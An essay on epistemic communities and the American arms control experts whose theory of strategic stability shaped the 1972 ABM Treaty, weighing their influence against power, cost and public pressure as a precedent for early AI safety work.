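# Expert communities that formed before a technology matured, as precedents for AI safety

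## What an epistemic community is and how its influence can be tested

Several small groups of experts have tried to shape the rules for a technology before it matured. Around 1960, a circle of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, which seeks to make war less likely by limiting weapons while letting both sides keep their arsenals. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. Between 1965 and 1988, climate scientists warned governments about warming that nobody could yet distinguish from natural variation. Later, a handful of academics wrote principles for solar geoengineering, the cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight, before anyone had deployed it. Political scientists call expert groups that pursue a policy together "epistemic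 communities" and have studied when governments listen to them.

Whether early experts influence governments is a practical question for people in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. The field began with a few researchers who wrote about machines that nobody had built, and its members (whether or not they count as an epistemic community) have had to decide where to put scarce money and years of work. Drafting rules years ahead may be worth a career if earlier experts changed what governments did, but it probably isn't if governments would have done much the same anyway. It is also possible that early experts do have influence and use it to write a mistaken view of the problem into law.

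### Haas's definition and causal chain

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

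- principled beliefs, that is, values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, an account of what produces the problem, from which they work out what each possible policy would lead to;
- notions of validity, their own agreed criteria for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

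They need not be natural scientists, and they need not hold formal meetings. In practice, Haas noted, the groups are fairly small.

An invented case shows what the definition excludes. Suppose a country is about to allow deep geothermal wells, and some test wells have set off small earthquakes. A dozen seismologists and engineers at different universities form an epistemic community if they agree that high injection pressure causes the tremors, agree on which measurements would settle a dispute about it, believe that householders should not bear the risk without being asked, and press the government for a cap on pressure. The drilling companies' association, which opposes any cap, is an interest group. The national geological society is a profession, because its members share methods and a good deal of knowledge but have no common aim regarding the wells, and some work for the drillers and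 others for the objectors. The residents who march against the wells are a protest movement, because they share an aim and values but have different concerns, such as earthquakes, groundwater or lorries.

Now suppose new data show that the type of rock is the cause and that pressure is harmless. On Haas's account, the seismologists would withdraw from the debate, at least until they had rethought their advice, while the association and the marchers would carry on. Haas himself uses economics to illustrate the difference between a profession and an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians, who share a view of what governments should do and work to bring it about, may form an epistemic community.

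Withdrawing in the face of bad data is a demanding standard, and real experts may not meet it. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviews the objections to Haas. Ronald Krebs suspects that members may be serving their careers or their own country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop object that experts who want results end up bargaining and building coalitions like everybody else in politics.

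Haas argued that such a group gains influence in three steps, which he called uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The process starts when officials do not know what to want. A government that hears of a threat to the ozone layer, for example, cannot easily tell where its interest lies, because the result depends on what other governments do and the consequences of acting are many and hard to estimate. It needs an account of how the physical or social process works, because raw data and guesses about other states' intentions will not help it much. Officials often fail to notice this need until a crisis disrupts their habits, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect.

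The experts then interpret the problem. They explain what causes what, which other issues depend on it, and who stands to gain or lose, and a government uses this to work out its own interests. They may also draft the policy, and they narrow politicians' options by ruling some out as unworkable. Much of this power comes from framing, because how the experts define the problem determines what counts as a solution and what gets ignored.

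Last, the experts' views become part of how institutions work. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, officials delegate work to them, and their assumptions become procedure. Adler and Haas (1992) argued in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, the closing essay of the same special issue, that expert influence persists mainly through the institutions that experts help to create. Such institutions can outlast the balance of power that made them possible.

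If this is right, experts who get involved early should have influence. Haas expected a community to have more effect where officials are regulating something for the first time and hold no firm views about it, and the pattern they set then to carry over into later decisions. The later studies that Cross tabulates also suggest that experts persuade more easily when they try to set the terms of the first debate than when they try to sway the decision itself. But the theory also requires officials who know they need advice, and there may be few of them before a technology matures.

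The three steps do not require the experts to be right. Haas wrote that he was concerned with a community's political influence, whether or not its advice was correct. He noted that an understanding everyone believes serves the common good may still have serious consequences that nobody foresaw.

### Rival explanations

A treaty or law may match what experts wanted even if they had little influence on it. One rival explanation is state power, and Haas accepted much of it. He wrote that networks of experts influence the form of particular policies, but that how far states follow the experts' preferences still depends strongly on the distribution of power among states. He based this partly on John Ikenberry's study, in the same special issue, of the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas took the study to show that expert agreement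 was possible only in areas at some distance from political struggle. Adler and Haas likewise argued that international cooperation depends on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts promote. So if a group convinces the US government and its ideas then spread abroad, the spread is partly due to American power.

Economic interest is a second candidate explanation. *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* predicts a country's position in environmental negotiations from how vulnerable it is to the damage and how much it would cost to cut the pollution. Countries that suffer badly and can act cheaply are "pushers", those in the opposite position are "draggers", and the mixed cases are "intermediates" and "bystanders". The study tested this on the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on acid rain and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone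 layer. The ozone layer is also one of Haas's cases, so both theories have been used to explain the same events. They are partly compatible, because a government can only count itself vulnerable to ozone loss if somebody has told it what ozone does, and the interest-based account takes that knowledge as given. Once governments had that knowledge, costs may still have determined which agreements each one signed.

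Public pressure can also produce a rule. Politicians may act because voters are frightened, then use an expert text to make the decision look respectable. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, names public opinion, ideology and powerful vested interests among the factors that can outweigh expert advice. Experts sometimes taught protesters what to fear, which makes it hard to determine how much credit each group deserves.

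Chance can also explain why a law matches what experts proposed. A sympathetic minister may happen to be in office when a draft is ready. And if many experts publish many proposals, some will resemble whatever law eventually passes, even if none of them influenced it. The only way to guard against this error is to also count the proposals that were never adopted.

### Criticism of the concept

Researchers have rarely counted epistemic communities. Cross complains that the literature consists largely of single case studies, many of them about scientists. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, points out that Haas's cases of international coordination are extreme examples because they show the most influence that experts can have. Successes alone cannot show how often experts fail, or which features of a community matter, since the communities that failed may have had the same features.

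A second fault is circularity. A researcher starts from a treaty, looks back for people who wanted something like it, calls them the epistemic community and concludes that their beliefs shaped the treaty. *The Epistemic Community Approach to European and East Asian Economic and Monetary Integration* (2000) argues that unless researchers justify their choice of members by a set procedure, they can always find a community whose beliefs fit the outcome of any policy. Because no result could then disprove the hypothesis, researchers need to identify the members from evidence other than the outcome. Where experts work with mathematical models, Haas suggested checking whether their key variables and equations agree.

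The term has also come to be used loosely. Dunlop found 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's essay. Few of them show that the experts they discuss shared the four kinds of belief, and most use the phrase for any group that gives advice. Cross reports a related complaint that the definition does not specify which of the four elements best explains what a community wants.

Olga Löblová, a political scientist who studies health policy, set out to address the neglect of cases where epistemic communities fail to influence policy. *Halted Diffusion* (Löblová, 2016) compares Poland and the Czech Republic, where experts wanted an agency for health technology assessment, which weighs the evidence on whether a drug or device is worth paying for. Poland set one up in 2005. The Czech Republic debated the idea between 2011 and 2013 and has none. From interviews with 66 people in the two countries,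 Löblová concluded that both had an epistemic community and that the two communities worked in similar ways. The Polish experts ran workshops for officials, got some of their members into influential positions in the health ministry, and persuaded the minister that assessment would solve problems he already had, including trouble with a European directive. Czech policy-makers did not feel that they needed assessment to solve their problems.

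Löblová's finding changes the first step of Haas's chain. Haas expected uncertainty to make officials seek advice, but the Polish experts succeeded in a fairly routine area of policy, and the Czech experts failed because nobody asked for their advice. Löblová therefore replaces uncertainty with demand for expert input. Officials may want that input because they don't know what to do, or because they want legitimacy or support in an argument. The comparison covers only two countries and one kind of agency, and the technology was already in use. Still, it shows that a competent and active community is not enough to influence policy, which a study of Poland alone could not have shown.

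### How to test for influence

A test of a community's influence has to measure its counterfactual influence, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly. Haas called the research techniques straightforward but painstaking, and they amount to three checks.

The simplest test is the order of events. If the experts shaped the policy, their idea should be on record before officials took an interest in it. Sometimes the officials came first. Dunlop describes "governmental" communities, in which policy-makers pick the members to justify a decision already taken or to calm an emotive issue. Her examples include the Delors Committee, the group of monetary experts that prepared the way for the euro. Amy Verdun had studied it as an epistemic community that was important to monetary union. In Dunlop's reading, European leaders had already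 chosen the goal, and the committee supplied the technical means. Even when the experts' idea came first, that is only weak evidence of influence, since the match with policy could be a coincidence.

Tracing texts and people gives better evidence of influence. Haas recommended searching early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews, and looking for names that recur on delegation lists or among those who write background reports and brief diplomats. An odd definition or a particular number that appears in a journal article and then in a draft bill is better evidence than a general idea, which several people might have had independently. Influence can be harder to trace inside government, though. Demortain (2017) observes that international bureaucracies have their own experts and help to shape the data on which their programmes rest, so expert knowledge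 is more diffuse than the idea of a community that owns it suggests.

The strongest test of a community's influence is to compare cases. Haas called for comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and for comparing policy before, during and after the period of activity. If countries without such experts adopted the same rule at the same time, the experts were probably not the cause. Löblová's design compares cases where experts were present but outcomes differed, which tests whether experts were sufficient. Both designs are hard to apply to new technologies. There may be few cases to compare, as in the 1960s, when only two countries had large nuclear arsenals. Governments also copy one another's rules, so a country without its own experts may have adopted a rule that another country's experts brought about.

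When no comparison is available, researchers can still list the other outcomes that were credible at the time and ask what ruled them out. Dunlop considers this method valuable and underused. It works best when researchers first set out what rival explanations predict. They work out what power, cost and public feeling would have led a government to do, then check whether the actual rule differs from that in the direction the experts wanted. Haas's concession about power suggests looking for such a difference in the form of the government's action, because experts may decide much of that form even if they have little to do with whether the government acts at all.

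### Five questions for each case

Haas referred his readers to the political scientist Alexander George's method for comparing cases, "structured, focused comparison," in which the researcher asks the same questions about every case. Five questions will work for groups as different as nuclear strategists and molecular biologists.

1. Who were the experts, and how many? The answer has to come from their publications and meetings, or the circular argument returns.
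2. How long before the technology or hazard matured did they start? This gives the order of events, and shows how long an idea had to wait for officials who wanted it.
3. Which framing did they choose? Usually others were available at the time, and some had able defenders.
4. What became a rule? A treaty, a law or an official target counts, and a much-cited paper does not. The trail from the experts to the text matters as much as the likeness between them.
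5. What did they leave out? Haas passes on a warning that heavy reliance on specialists from a single domain can lead to bad decisions, because it neglects what other disciplines know or the social ends that the decision is supposed to serve.

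## American arms control experts and the ABM Treaty, 1958 to 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against nuclear missiles. Governments do not usually agree to leave their own cities exposed. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) traced the treaty to American experts who had explained, about twelve years earlier, why two enemies might both be safer without such defenses. Adler wrote for the same special issue as Haas and used the same definition of an epistemic community, so the case tests Haas's theory in military affairs, where one might expect outside experts to have little influence.

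### Surprise attack and the two Geneva conferences

The experts came to the subject from different backgrounds. Many of the physicists had worked on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War and had advised the armed forces since. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, eighteen scientists served on the first President's Science Advisory Committee, including Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner. Economists and mathematicians worked at the RAND Corporation, a research company under contract to the US Air Force, where Albert Wohlstetter had studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. Other scientists hoped for disarmament and met Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957.

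The arms control experts disagreed about why a nuclear war might start. Some thought that countries quarrel because their interests clash, and that weapons are a symptom. Others thought that the weapons themselves made the two sides afraid of each other. Adler still counts them as one community because both groups supported the same measures in the short term. Wiesner came to arms control from defence work. He had been staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of how to protect the country, and concluded from it that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept trying to match that effort.

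In 1958 the two governments asked experts to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. The American scientists also had a national interest in mind. According to a history of the science committee made available by the human rights organisation ICAAD, they concluded that a halt to testing would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years.

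The other Geneva conference dealt with surprise attack. On 3 June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had asked the science committee to look into the subject, and on 2 July the Soviet government proposed a meeting of experts. So officials wanted advice before most of the experts had a theory to offer, although Wohlstetter had been working on the problem for years. This fits Löblová's view that experts need someone in government who wants their help.

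According to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, delegations from five countries on each side met from 10 November to 18 December. The American delegation included Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the science committee. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* lists Wohlstetter as one of its advisers. Officials in Washington had argued beforehand about what the delegation could discuss. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, described the choice as whether to keep to methods of inspection or also consider limits on the size and readiness of forces. In Geneva the chief American delegate, William Foster, tried to keep the conference on technical matters. The participants suspended it without an agreement, and Twining (1959), in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, noted that it would need new terms of reference before it could meet again.

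The conference failed diplomatically, but the preparations for it gave the field its central idea, stability. American analysts chose stability as their criterion for judging inspection schemes. They called a situation unstable if it would be in either country's interest to attack the other by surprise. They assumed that a rational attacker would strike only if it could do a certain amount of damage while keeping the damage from retaliation tolerable. *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958) applied the criterion to the forces that the two sides were expected to have in 1962.

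The delegates also had difficulty with inspection, because inspectors who can warn of an attack also learn where the other side's forces are. Foster reported afterwards, in a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that Soviet secrecy about missile bases served the same purpose as hardening them against attack. Inspections that reassured the Americans could therefore make the Soviet Union easier to attack.

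### The founding texts

By 1960, discussion groups and seminars on arms limitation had been meeting around Boston for two years, but they had almost nothing to read on the subject. Wiesner wrote in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, that even the secret literature contained little about it. He also complained that the American delegations had gone to both Geneva conferences with very inadequate technical preparation and no definite national position.

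The special issue was meant to fill the gap. Its editor, the physicist Gerald Holton, thought that nobody could have assembled such a collection a year earlier. On 20 and 21 May 1960, most of its twenty or so authors met about forty other people to discuss the drafts, so a fair estimate is that the community had sixty active members at the time. Adler reports that a revised edition of 20,000 copies sold out the next year and was reprinted.

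Contributors to the 1960 issue ranged from the psychologist Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament, to the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and wrote about openness. The most influential statement of the new approach was *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) first printed in that issue. Until then most people had regarded any limit on weapons as a step towards having none. Schelling pointed out that measures against surprise attack instead leave each side able to retaliate, and are meant to make its retaliatory forces safer from attack, less prone to accidents and less dependent on quick decisions.

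Schelling argued that if weapons are easy to destroy on the ground, whoever fires first does much better than whoever fires second. Both governments know this, so in a crisis, one that does not want war may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Both sides would be safer if striking first gave no advantage, and Schelling thought they could cooperate to remove the advantage without trusting each other at all. He compared the result to the exchange of hostages between ancient rulers who hated each other.

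By this reasoning, weapons that could kill civilians but could not hit missiles were better than weapons accurate enough to hit them, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. Arms control might require more weapons of some kinds and might cost more than an arms race. It also did not have to involve treaties. Schelling's example was the halt to nuclear testing then in force. Each side observed it without a signed agreement because it expected the other to resume testing if it did.

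He expected objections from people who believed that arms cause wars, and replied that disarmament has dangers of its own. When both sides have few weapons, a little cheating brings a large advantage, so an arms race that starts from a low level might be more violent. He was less confident about his own method. Deciding whether a weapon is stabilising takes a lot of analysis, experts will disagree, and the answer may change within a year. A satellite that one side welcomes as a source of warning may turn out to be useful for finding targets.

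Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, turned this approach into a book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. This definition allowed weapons designers and advocates of disarmament to work on the same proposals.

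### How the number of warheads changes the incentive to attack

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It depends on the design of the weapons. For example, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead aimed at a silo has an independent 0.8 probability of destroying it. Two warheads then destroy the silo with probability 0.96, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

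| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos attacked, with two warheads each | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missiles destroyed | 480 | 960 |
| Missiles used up for each one destroyed | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 520 | 40 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |

If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker that fires all of them, two at each silo, destroys 480 missiles and has none left, while its victim has 520. Firing one at each silo would destroy 800, but the attacker would still use up more missiles than it destroys. This is true however it aims, because a missile with one warhead can destroy at most one missile and sometimes fails. If both governments understand this, neither has a reason to fire first, and each can wait during a crisis.

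Putting three warheads on each missile reverses the result. The attacker needs 2,000 warheads to aim two at every silo, and 667 missiles can carry that many. The attack destroys 960 missiles, leaving the victim with 40 and the attacker with 333. Neither side has more missiles than before, but each now has to worry that the other will fire first, which gives it a reason to fire first itself.

A defence against missiles then looks dangerous. The victim's 40 missiles carry 120 warheads. If the attacker has 100 interceptors and each stops one warhead, only 20 get through. Against a full first strike of 3,000 warheads, the same interceptors would let 2,900 through. They are therefore much more useful to a country that attacks first and faces a weakened reply than to one that waits to be attacked. A government that sees its enemy building interceptors may add missiles or plan to fire at the first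 warning, even if the enemy only wanted to protect its people.

The calculation leaves out bombers and submarines. Submarines matter most because an attacker cannot find them to target them, and Schelling considered them unusually stable weapons for that reason. The argument applies to defending cities, which the experts opposed, but not to defending missile silos. Interceptors that protect silos would make a first strike less attractive because more of the victim's missiles would survive. The historian Benjamin Wilson has since argued that the experts' idea of stability also served the weapons programmes it was supposed to restrain.

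### The argument over missile defence in Washington

Several of the experts entered government when John Kennedy became president in 1961. Wiesner became his science adviser. That September, Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the subject its own staff and budget. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had written the chapter on government organisation in Daedalus, sponsored the bill, and Foster, who had led the delegation at Geneva, became the first director. The seminars continued. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, described a series at Harvard's Center for International Affairs that included Walt Rostow and Carl Kaysen, who both worked in the White House. The hotline and the partial test ban soon put some of the new ideas into practice in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

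The army wanted to build a missile defence. Harold Brown, a physicist who directed research at the Pentagon under Kennedy, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Harold Brown, 1986* (1986) that Eisenhower had refused several times to deploy an early system called Nike Zeus, and that some of the military pressed Kennedy for it again. Brown considered the system primitive. Any competent engineer could have advised against a defence that would not work, without a theory of stability, so opposition to Nike Zeus is not by itself evidence of the arms control experts' influence.

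The pressure grew after the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor missile in November 1964. By January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were asking President Lyndon Johnson for a system around 25 cities. They estimated that it would cost $10 billion over ten years and might save 30 to 50 million lives. Johnson called a meeting, and the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists all four people who had served as the president's science adviser since 1957 among those attending. Johnson decided to hold back full deployment and try to negotiate first.

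In June 1967, President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, he asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain the American view of missile defences. McNamara later described the reasoning in an interview kept by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Suppose a country needs 1,000 missiles to be sure that it can retaliate. If its enemy builds a defence, 1,000 are no longer enough, and the country has to build more. Limits on missiles therefore cannot last without limits on defences too.

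Kosygin was not persuaded. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, the official summary, gives several reasons, only some of which concern the theory. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences, although McNamara told him at the table that they wanted to limit both. He was shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and complained of a commercial approach to the problem. Two days later Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the war in Vietnam continued.

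A Soviet diplomat later suggested, in a conversation published by the National Security Archive, that the setting had been a mistake. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, whom he had found much more convincing in private. He also described an extended debate about missile defence that was already dividing the Soviet government when McNamara spoke. He said opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that diplomats could not answer.

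The experts had not won in Washington either. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defence with seventeen sites, citing the threat from China. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos, and the Senate came within one vote of stopping it. Many scientists testified or wrote against these systems. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured a defence, complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on such matters opposed it.

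### How the Soviet position changed

Soviet officials had several chances to hear the American argument before Glassboro. Adler cites a paper on missile defence and the arms race that the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. From 1965 the Harvard chemist Paul Doty ran a Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which met for ten years. Americans in such meetings often expected to convince their Soviet counterparts by logic alone. In the early 1960s, Soviet military planners had shown no interest in the technical approach to arms control.

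Within a few years of Glassboro, the two governments had almost exchanged the positions that Kosygin thought they held there. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed formal talks until November 1969. In an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Yuriy Lebedev, a military expert at the talks, recalled that both delegations had started with offensive weapons and had come to see ABM deployment as the main problem. By the end of 1970 the Soviet side was proposing a treaty on defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

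It is harder to establish how much of this was due to Soviet scientists. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) uses party archives and interviews to study scientists who worked across the border. Documents from 1957 and 1960 show that the secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee dealt with Soviet participation in Pugwash and in a conference on nuclear tests. This could mean that the scientists were merely following instructions. It also means that they had a channel to the people who made policy, which few American professors had.

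Evangelista argues that such a line mattered a great deal in a centralised state. Scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but once they persuaded it, the rest of the government followed. After 1989 they could promote their views far more freely but had less success getting them carried out. His clearest evidence comes from the 1980s, when scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and the response to President Reagan's plan for space-based missile defence. For the years before 1972, his account shows how the ideas could have reached Soviet leaders, but not that they determined any decision.

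The timing also allows for a purely Soviet explanation, in which the generals had their own reasons to reconsider. Soviet military writers were discussing a change of doctrine in 1964 and 1965, at about the same time as the meeting at Udaipur and well before McNamara's lunch.

### Adler's account and its rivals

Adler describes this history as a kind of evolution. In the first stage, innovation, the experts produced new ideas about nuclear war and how to control it. In the second, selection, the American government chose these ideas over others, such as plans for winning a nuclear war or for abolishing nuclear weapons. In the third, diffusion, the government and the scientists spread the ideas to the Soviet Union. In the fourth, retention, the ideas lasted because treaties, agencies and habits of negotiation came to depend on them. In most of Haas's examples, a community's members live in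 many countries and each persuade their own government. The arms control experts were American, and their government, a superpower, did much of the persuading for them.

The people involved and the documents support a good part of this. Haas's check for recurring names finds several. Henry Kissinger, who served on the editorial board of the Daedalus issue, was Nixon's national security adviser during the negotiations. Paul Nitze and Harold Brown, who both took part in the conference of May 1960, served on the American delegation, which was led by Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The theory also appears in the treaty's preamble, which states that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for designing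 an agreement with the Soviet Union.

The same people disagreed about missile defence, which makes it hard to call them a single community. Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York wrote an article against missile defence that Nitze called outrageous. Wohlstetter supported Safeguard, and Kahn wanted a defence. Donald Brennan, the guest editor who had planned the Daedalus issue, became one of the treaty's best-known critics and popularised the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to mock the theory behind it. A fair test has to select the community's members from the meetings and publications of 1960, and that group includes people on both sides of the question the treaty settled. Adler concedes that the community was an aggregation of factions. It would be more accurate to credit the treaty to one faction, which included most of the physicists, than to the whole community.

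Adler's evidence also needs some care, because he cites personal communications from Schelling, a participant, and thanks him for comments. Participants remember things that documents leave out, but they are not the best judges of their own importance.

The main rival explanation is that parity and cost would have produced a treaty anyway. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 American broadcast, argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved missile talks unless the country felt strong enough to deal with the United States as an equal. Money mattered to both Johnson and Kosygin. At Glassboro, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin told Johnson that he was preparing a three-year budget and was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes. Adler himself lists several such Soviet motives, including savings,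 the wish to make parity official and a belief that the Americans were ahead in technology. If Soviet leaders expected to lose a race in missile defence, they had a good reason to ban it, whatever they thought of strategic stability.

Public protest contributed too, especially near the American cities where the army planned to put interceptors. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) reviewed his earlier work on American protest movements, including a study of the campaign against ABMs. He found that protesters could force arms control onto the government's agenda but had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. The experts are an obvious candidate to explain those details.

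The experts' ideas became law in 1972 only where they matched the governments' interests. The most useful evidence is that the agreements did not limit multiple warheads. In the calculation above, these do more harm than defences because they give an advantage to the side that strikes first. If the theory had decided the outcome, the two governments would have restricted them at least as firmly as defences. Instead, a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads and had begun to deploy them, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. ABM systems, by contrast, were expensive and unpopular, and it was doubtful that they would work.

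Parity and cost probably explain why both governments were willing to sign a treaty, but they explain its content less well. Two governments that only wanted to save money could have agreed to cap military budgets, which Johnson and Kosygin both talked about at Glassboro, or to let each side defend a few cities. Officials had to be persuaded that defending cities could itself be a threat, and the experts had made that argument by the early 1960s. Their advice may also have helped keep the United States from building a large system before negotiations began. Such a system would have made an agreement harder to reach. Without the experts, the superpowers would probably still have reached some agreement, but probably in a quite different form.

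### What remains of the treaties

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota and closed it within months. In 1985, when Reagan's missile defense plan threatened the treaty, the chief of the Soviet general staff still defended it in *Pravda* as a barrier to an arms race in strategic weapons.

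The American institutions proved less durable. The government merged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department in 1999. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, saying that it needed defences against smaller hostile states and terrorists. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush used the treaty's exit clause, and Adler had counted work on withdrawal conditions among the community's contributions.

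Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer, through a series of agreements that ended with New START. That treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* recounts that inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently never replied.

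New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). Trump said he wanted a new and modernised treaty instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that no negotiations were under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, and said that both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

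## What the idea of strategic stability left out

Emanuel Adler credits the arms control experts with helping to restrain the arms race, but Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, thinks they helped to keep it going. His *Strange Stability* (2025) is the main challenge to accounts like Adler's. It argues that the leading advisers had close ties to the organisations that designed and built the weapons, and that their theory steered debate away from disarmament.

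### Where the idea came from

Wilson said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, that American strategists were talking about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, and that they often used the theory of strategic stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He was disputing the usual account, in which strategists discovered that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, and governments then put missiles in silos and submarines. Wohlstetter's work on protecting bombers fits Wilson's account, because it began several years before the preparations for Geneva made stability the criterion.

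The vocabulary came from other fields. Wilson traces "deterrence" to nineteenth-century criminology and finds that lawyers brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, used the word in 1951 when he argued for thousands of atomic weapons, chiefly because they were cheap. "Stability" came into use later in the 1950s. Most strategists and historians have thought that it was inherent in the logic of deterrence, but *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) traces Schelling's version of it to macroeconomics.

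People who borrowed the word "stability" from different fields did not always mean the same thing by it. *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of a talk Wilson gave while writing his dissertation, contrasts the strategic analysts with Jerome Wiesner, who had trained as a control engineer. The analysts wanted a balance in which neither side would strike. Wiesner wanted agreements and inspections that would keep correcting the arms race over many years, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. These aims can conflict. A new missile that is harder to destroy improves the analysts' balance, but it worsens the arms race if the other side responds with a new missile of its own.

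Wilson's chronology weakens any claim that the theory produced the silos and submarines. It does less to weaken the experts' claim to have shaped the ABM Treaty. An air force will protect its own bombers without any theory, but it has no obvious reason to want the enemy's missiles to be safe too, or to leave its own cities undefended. Those two aims were the new parts of the theory, and the treaty depended on leaving cities undefended.

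Some scholars of nuclear strategy share Wilson's suspicion of the word "stability." The historian Francis Gavin quotes Wilson in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), he recalled that everyone treated stability as an obvious good and that people looked at him as if he were crazy when he asked what it meant. Gavin still credits Schelling's ideas with leading directly to the strategic arms talks.

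### Bethe, Garwin and the *Scientific American* article

Wilson calls the advisers "R&D elites". Many consulted for weapons contractors or worked at Pentagon-funded laboratories. In his account, they disagreed about which weapons to deploy but always recommended more research and development. He also accuses some of opposing missile programmes in public while supporting generous funding for them in private.

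Wilson's best-known example is a March 1968 *Scientific American* article by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. They wrote about Sentinel, the light missile defence that McNamara had announced six months earlier. According to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter from the time, they argued that China could defeat the $5 billion system by combining tactics with cheap devices to help warheads get through. The Pentagon responded by discussing better interceptors, radars and warning systems. This fits Wilson's argument because a technical objection to a weapon can become a reason to pay for a better one.

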